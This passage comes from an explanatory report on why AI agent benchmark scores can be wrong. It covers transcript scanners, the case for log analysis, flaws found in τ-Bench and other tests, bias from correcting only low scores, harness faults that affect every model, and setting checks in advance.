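Most alarms were false, so a person still has to check them. Commands routinely fail in agent tasks, and the scanner often did not separate intended failures from unintended ones. For example, CORE-Bench omits software packages because installing them is part of the task. The 74% figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 100%, because reviewers confirmed only ten tool failures in the test set. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

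The scanners still found real flaws. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent has to give the colour of a line in a graph, and the grader rejects "light blue" because the answer key has "blue". Other tasks don't specify how many digits a number should have. In SWE-bench Verified, the scanners found unstated requirements like those OpenAI's audit found.

Mohl and colleagues also calculate how many transcripts to check. If a share v of transcripts contains a flaw and the reader notices a share s of those, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

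(1 − v × s)ⁿ

A person who notices 80% of flawed transcripts has to read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw to be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 5% of all transcripts. A scanner that detects half of the flawed transcripts has to check about 120. GPT-5.4 detected 25% on ambiguous formats, and at that rate a scanner has to check about 240.

A scanner can only find problems that appear in the transcript. If the scorer misreads the answer after the agent has finished, and the log includes neither the verdict nor the answer key, the transcript will look like a successful run that scored zero for no visible reason.

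### The case for log analysis

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust an agent's pass rate until someone has examined the logs. They collect examples of faults that lowered scores, including a scoring bug that caused METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on METR's software tasks. On CORE-Bench, an overly narrow tolerance for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

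Researchers checked the airline part of τ-Bench, where an agent handles a simulated customer's request, looks things up in a database and has to follow company policy. They used language models to search the logs of 13 agents for doubtful failures, then checked the tasks by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had a flaw: nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

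The score was the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to solve five times out of five. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed half, so those tasks had added almost nothing but zeros to the original score.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis. The first is that a well-designed benchmark wouldn't need it. They agree in theory, but say designers can't foresee everything an agent will do in a long task. SWE-bench Verified supports their point, since it kept many flaws despite expert review.

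The second objection is that only results matter, since a customer doesn't care how an agent solved the problem. The reply is that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that failed because of a broken database may succeed with a working one, and an evaluator can't tell this from the pass rate alone.

The third objection is that log analysis shares the weaknesses of the tests it checks, because it too is expensive and relies on fallible language models. The reply is that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than extra runs. This reply is only partly convincing. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks that the researchers considered flawed, but a third of the tasks it flagged were sound. Human judgment varies too. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks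 by hand, and the two teams agreed on 41.

Log analysis is a good way to find possible faults, but it can't reliably show that there are none. A count of empty replies can find missing data in seconds, so log analysis is necessary only when the missing measurement looks like an ordinary failure, as it did with B4.

### Corrections that mostly raise scores

People tend to look for faults when a score disappoints them. Dubois and colleagues began reading transcripts because performance was "unexpectedly low", and the UK institute's first manual review covered only failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that agents almost never solved, and they instructed the language models to stop if a run had passed. Their search was therefore designed to find runs that were wrongly marked as failures. A τ-Bench task that gives credit for bad work could still be among the 25 they kept,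 in which case 40.0% is too high.

Investigating only low scores can distort the results. Suppose ten models would all score 60% on a perfect test, but faults lower three scores to 50% and raise three others to 70%. The average is still 60%. If the evaluator investigates and repairs only the three low scores, the average rises to 63%, so the overall result is less accurate even though every repair was correct.

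Faults that raise scores can be just as large. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an agent benchmark on which 94.3% of 4,320 attempts had passed. A fault had caused the scorer to read the state of the reference solution. When the researchers reran each agent's stored tool calls on a clean database and compared the result with the correct one, only 65.5% of the attempts passed. Individual agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points, enough to change which models were in the leading group. An evaluator who investigated only low scores would have had no reason to look at this benchmark.

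The bias can also depend on which model the evaluator wants to win. *Faster and Better?* (2026) examines tests that compare an ordinary robot-control model with faster versions. On one set of tasks, fixing bugs raised the ordinary model's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first. Someone promoting a faster method has little reason to ask why the ordinary model did so badly. On another task, a stricter success check lowered the ordinary model's score from 35% to 31% and lowered the score of ProbeFlow, a faster method, from 19% to 9%.

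In a safety test, the pattern reverses, because a surprising zero is the good news that nobody investigates.

A repaired extractor can also be too lenient and give credit for an answer that the model mentioned but didn't choose. In Aamir and Bin Adil's example, the right answer is Mars and the model says "it's not Mars, it's Venus", which a search for "Mars" counts as correct. Replacing that search with a judge raised the measured rate of abandoned answers by about 18 points for one model and 24 for the other. MedVision's second extractor can add answers but can't overrule the strict first extractor, so if the first one picks the wrong number, the error remains.

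*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes similar problems in its own work. An extractor could read only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the software counted the rest as wrong. An early rerun with a new scoring method gave the model a perfect score, but the dataset lists the right answers first, so even a slight preference for early options had inflated the result. One of the audit's repairs also introduced a new bug.

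A suspicious result can occur without a fault in the evaluation. *Position* describes a harness in which scores never rose above 90.5% of the best published result. The developers suspected their own software, but the cause was that the tested model always chose the same text-processing component, which could not score any higher.

### Faults that affect every model

A fault that affects all models equally creates no difference between their scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested four models for social bias through three widely used agent frameworks. The questions don't contain enough information to identify the person they ask about, so the fair answer is often "unknown". None of the models ever chose it, which looked like evidence that the frameworks made models much more biased.

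The models had never seen the answer options. The dataset stores the options separately from the questions, and the software that loaded questions into the frameworks left them out. The researchers' main harness included them. Comparing the four models would not have revealed the fault, and the difference between the two harnesses at first looked like a real effect. The researchers found the cause by reading the exact text the models received and comparing how many usable answers remained in each condition.

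Reading a few complete prompts takes only minutes, and it is one of the few checks that work even if every score is wrong in the same way. Running known answers through the harness also works in that case, because it doesn't depend on differences between models.

### Choosing the checks in advance

An evaluator can reduce one-sided correction, such as checking only low scores, by writing down the checks before seeing any scores. The plan might require investigating every model with more than 2% unreadable replies, whatever its score. That rule would have flagged both the near-zero scores on CyberMetric and Gemma-4's perfect score on CTI-Bench, which was based on two readable answers out of 1,000.

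The plan should also cover passes. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling transcripts from both successful and failed attempts, including successes that took suspiciously few steps. If a careful reader checks 60 randomly chosen passes and finds them all genuine, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passes are false. Dubois and colleagues also advise that people who check a scanner's work shouldn't know its verdicts or the result the researcher expects.

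Aamir and Bin Adil show how a rule set in advance can restrain researchers. They had decided that a pattern inside the model needed a score of at least 0.70 to count as usable, so they reported Qwen's score of 0.582 as a failure. Without the rule, they could have presented it as a discovery, because it was just above the level that chance alone would usually produce.

Evaluators can't list every fault beforehand. If they discover a new one partway through, they should fix it, apply the fix to every model, including those whose scores looked fine, and publish the results from before and after. If a new answer extractor raises one model's score by 30 points and lowers another's by 5, readers need to see both changes.
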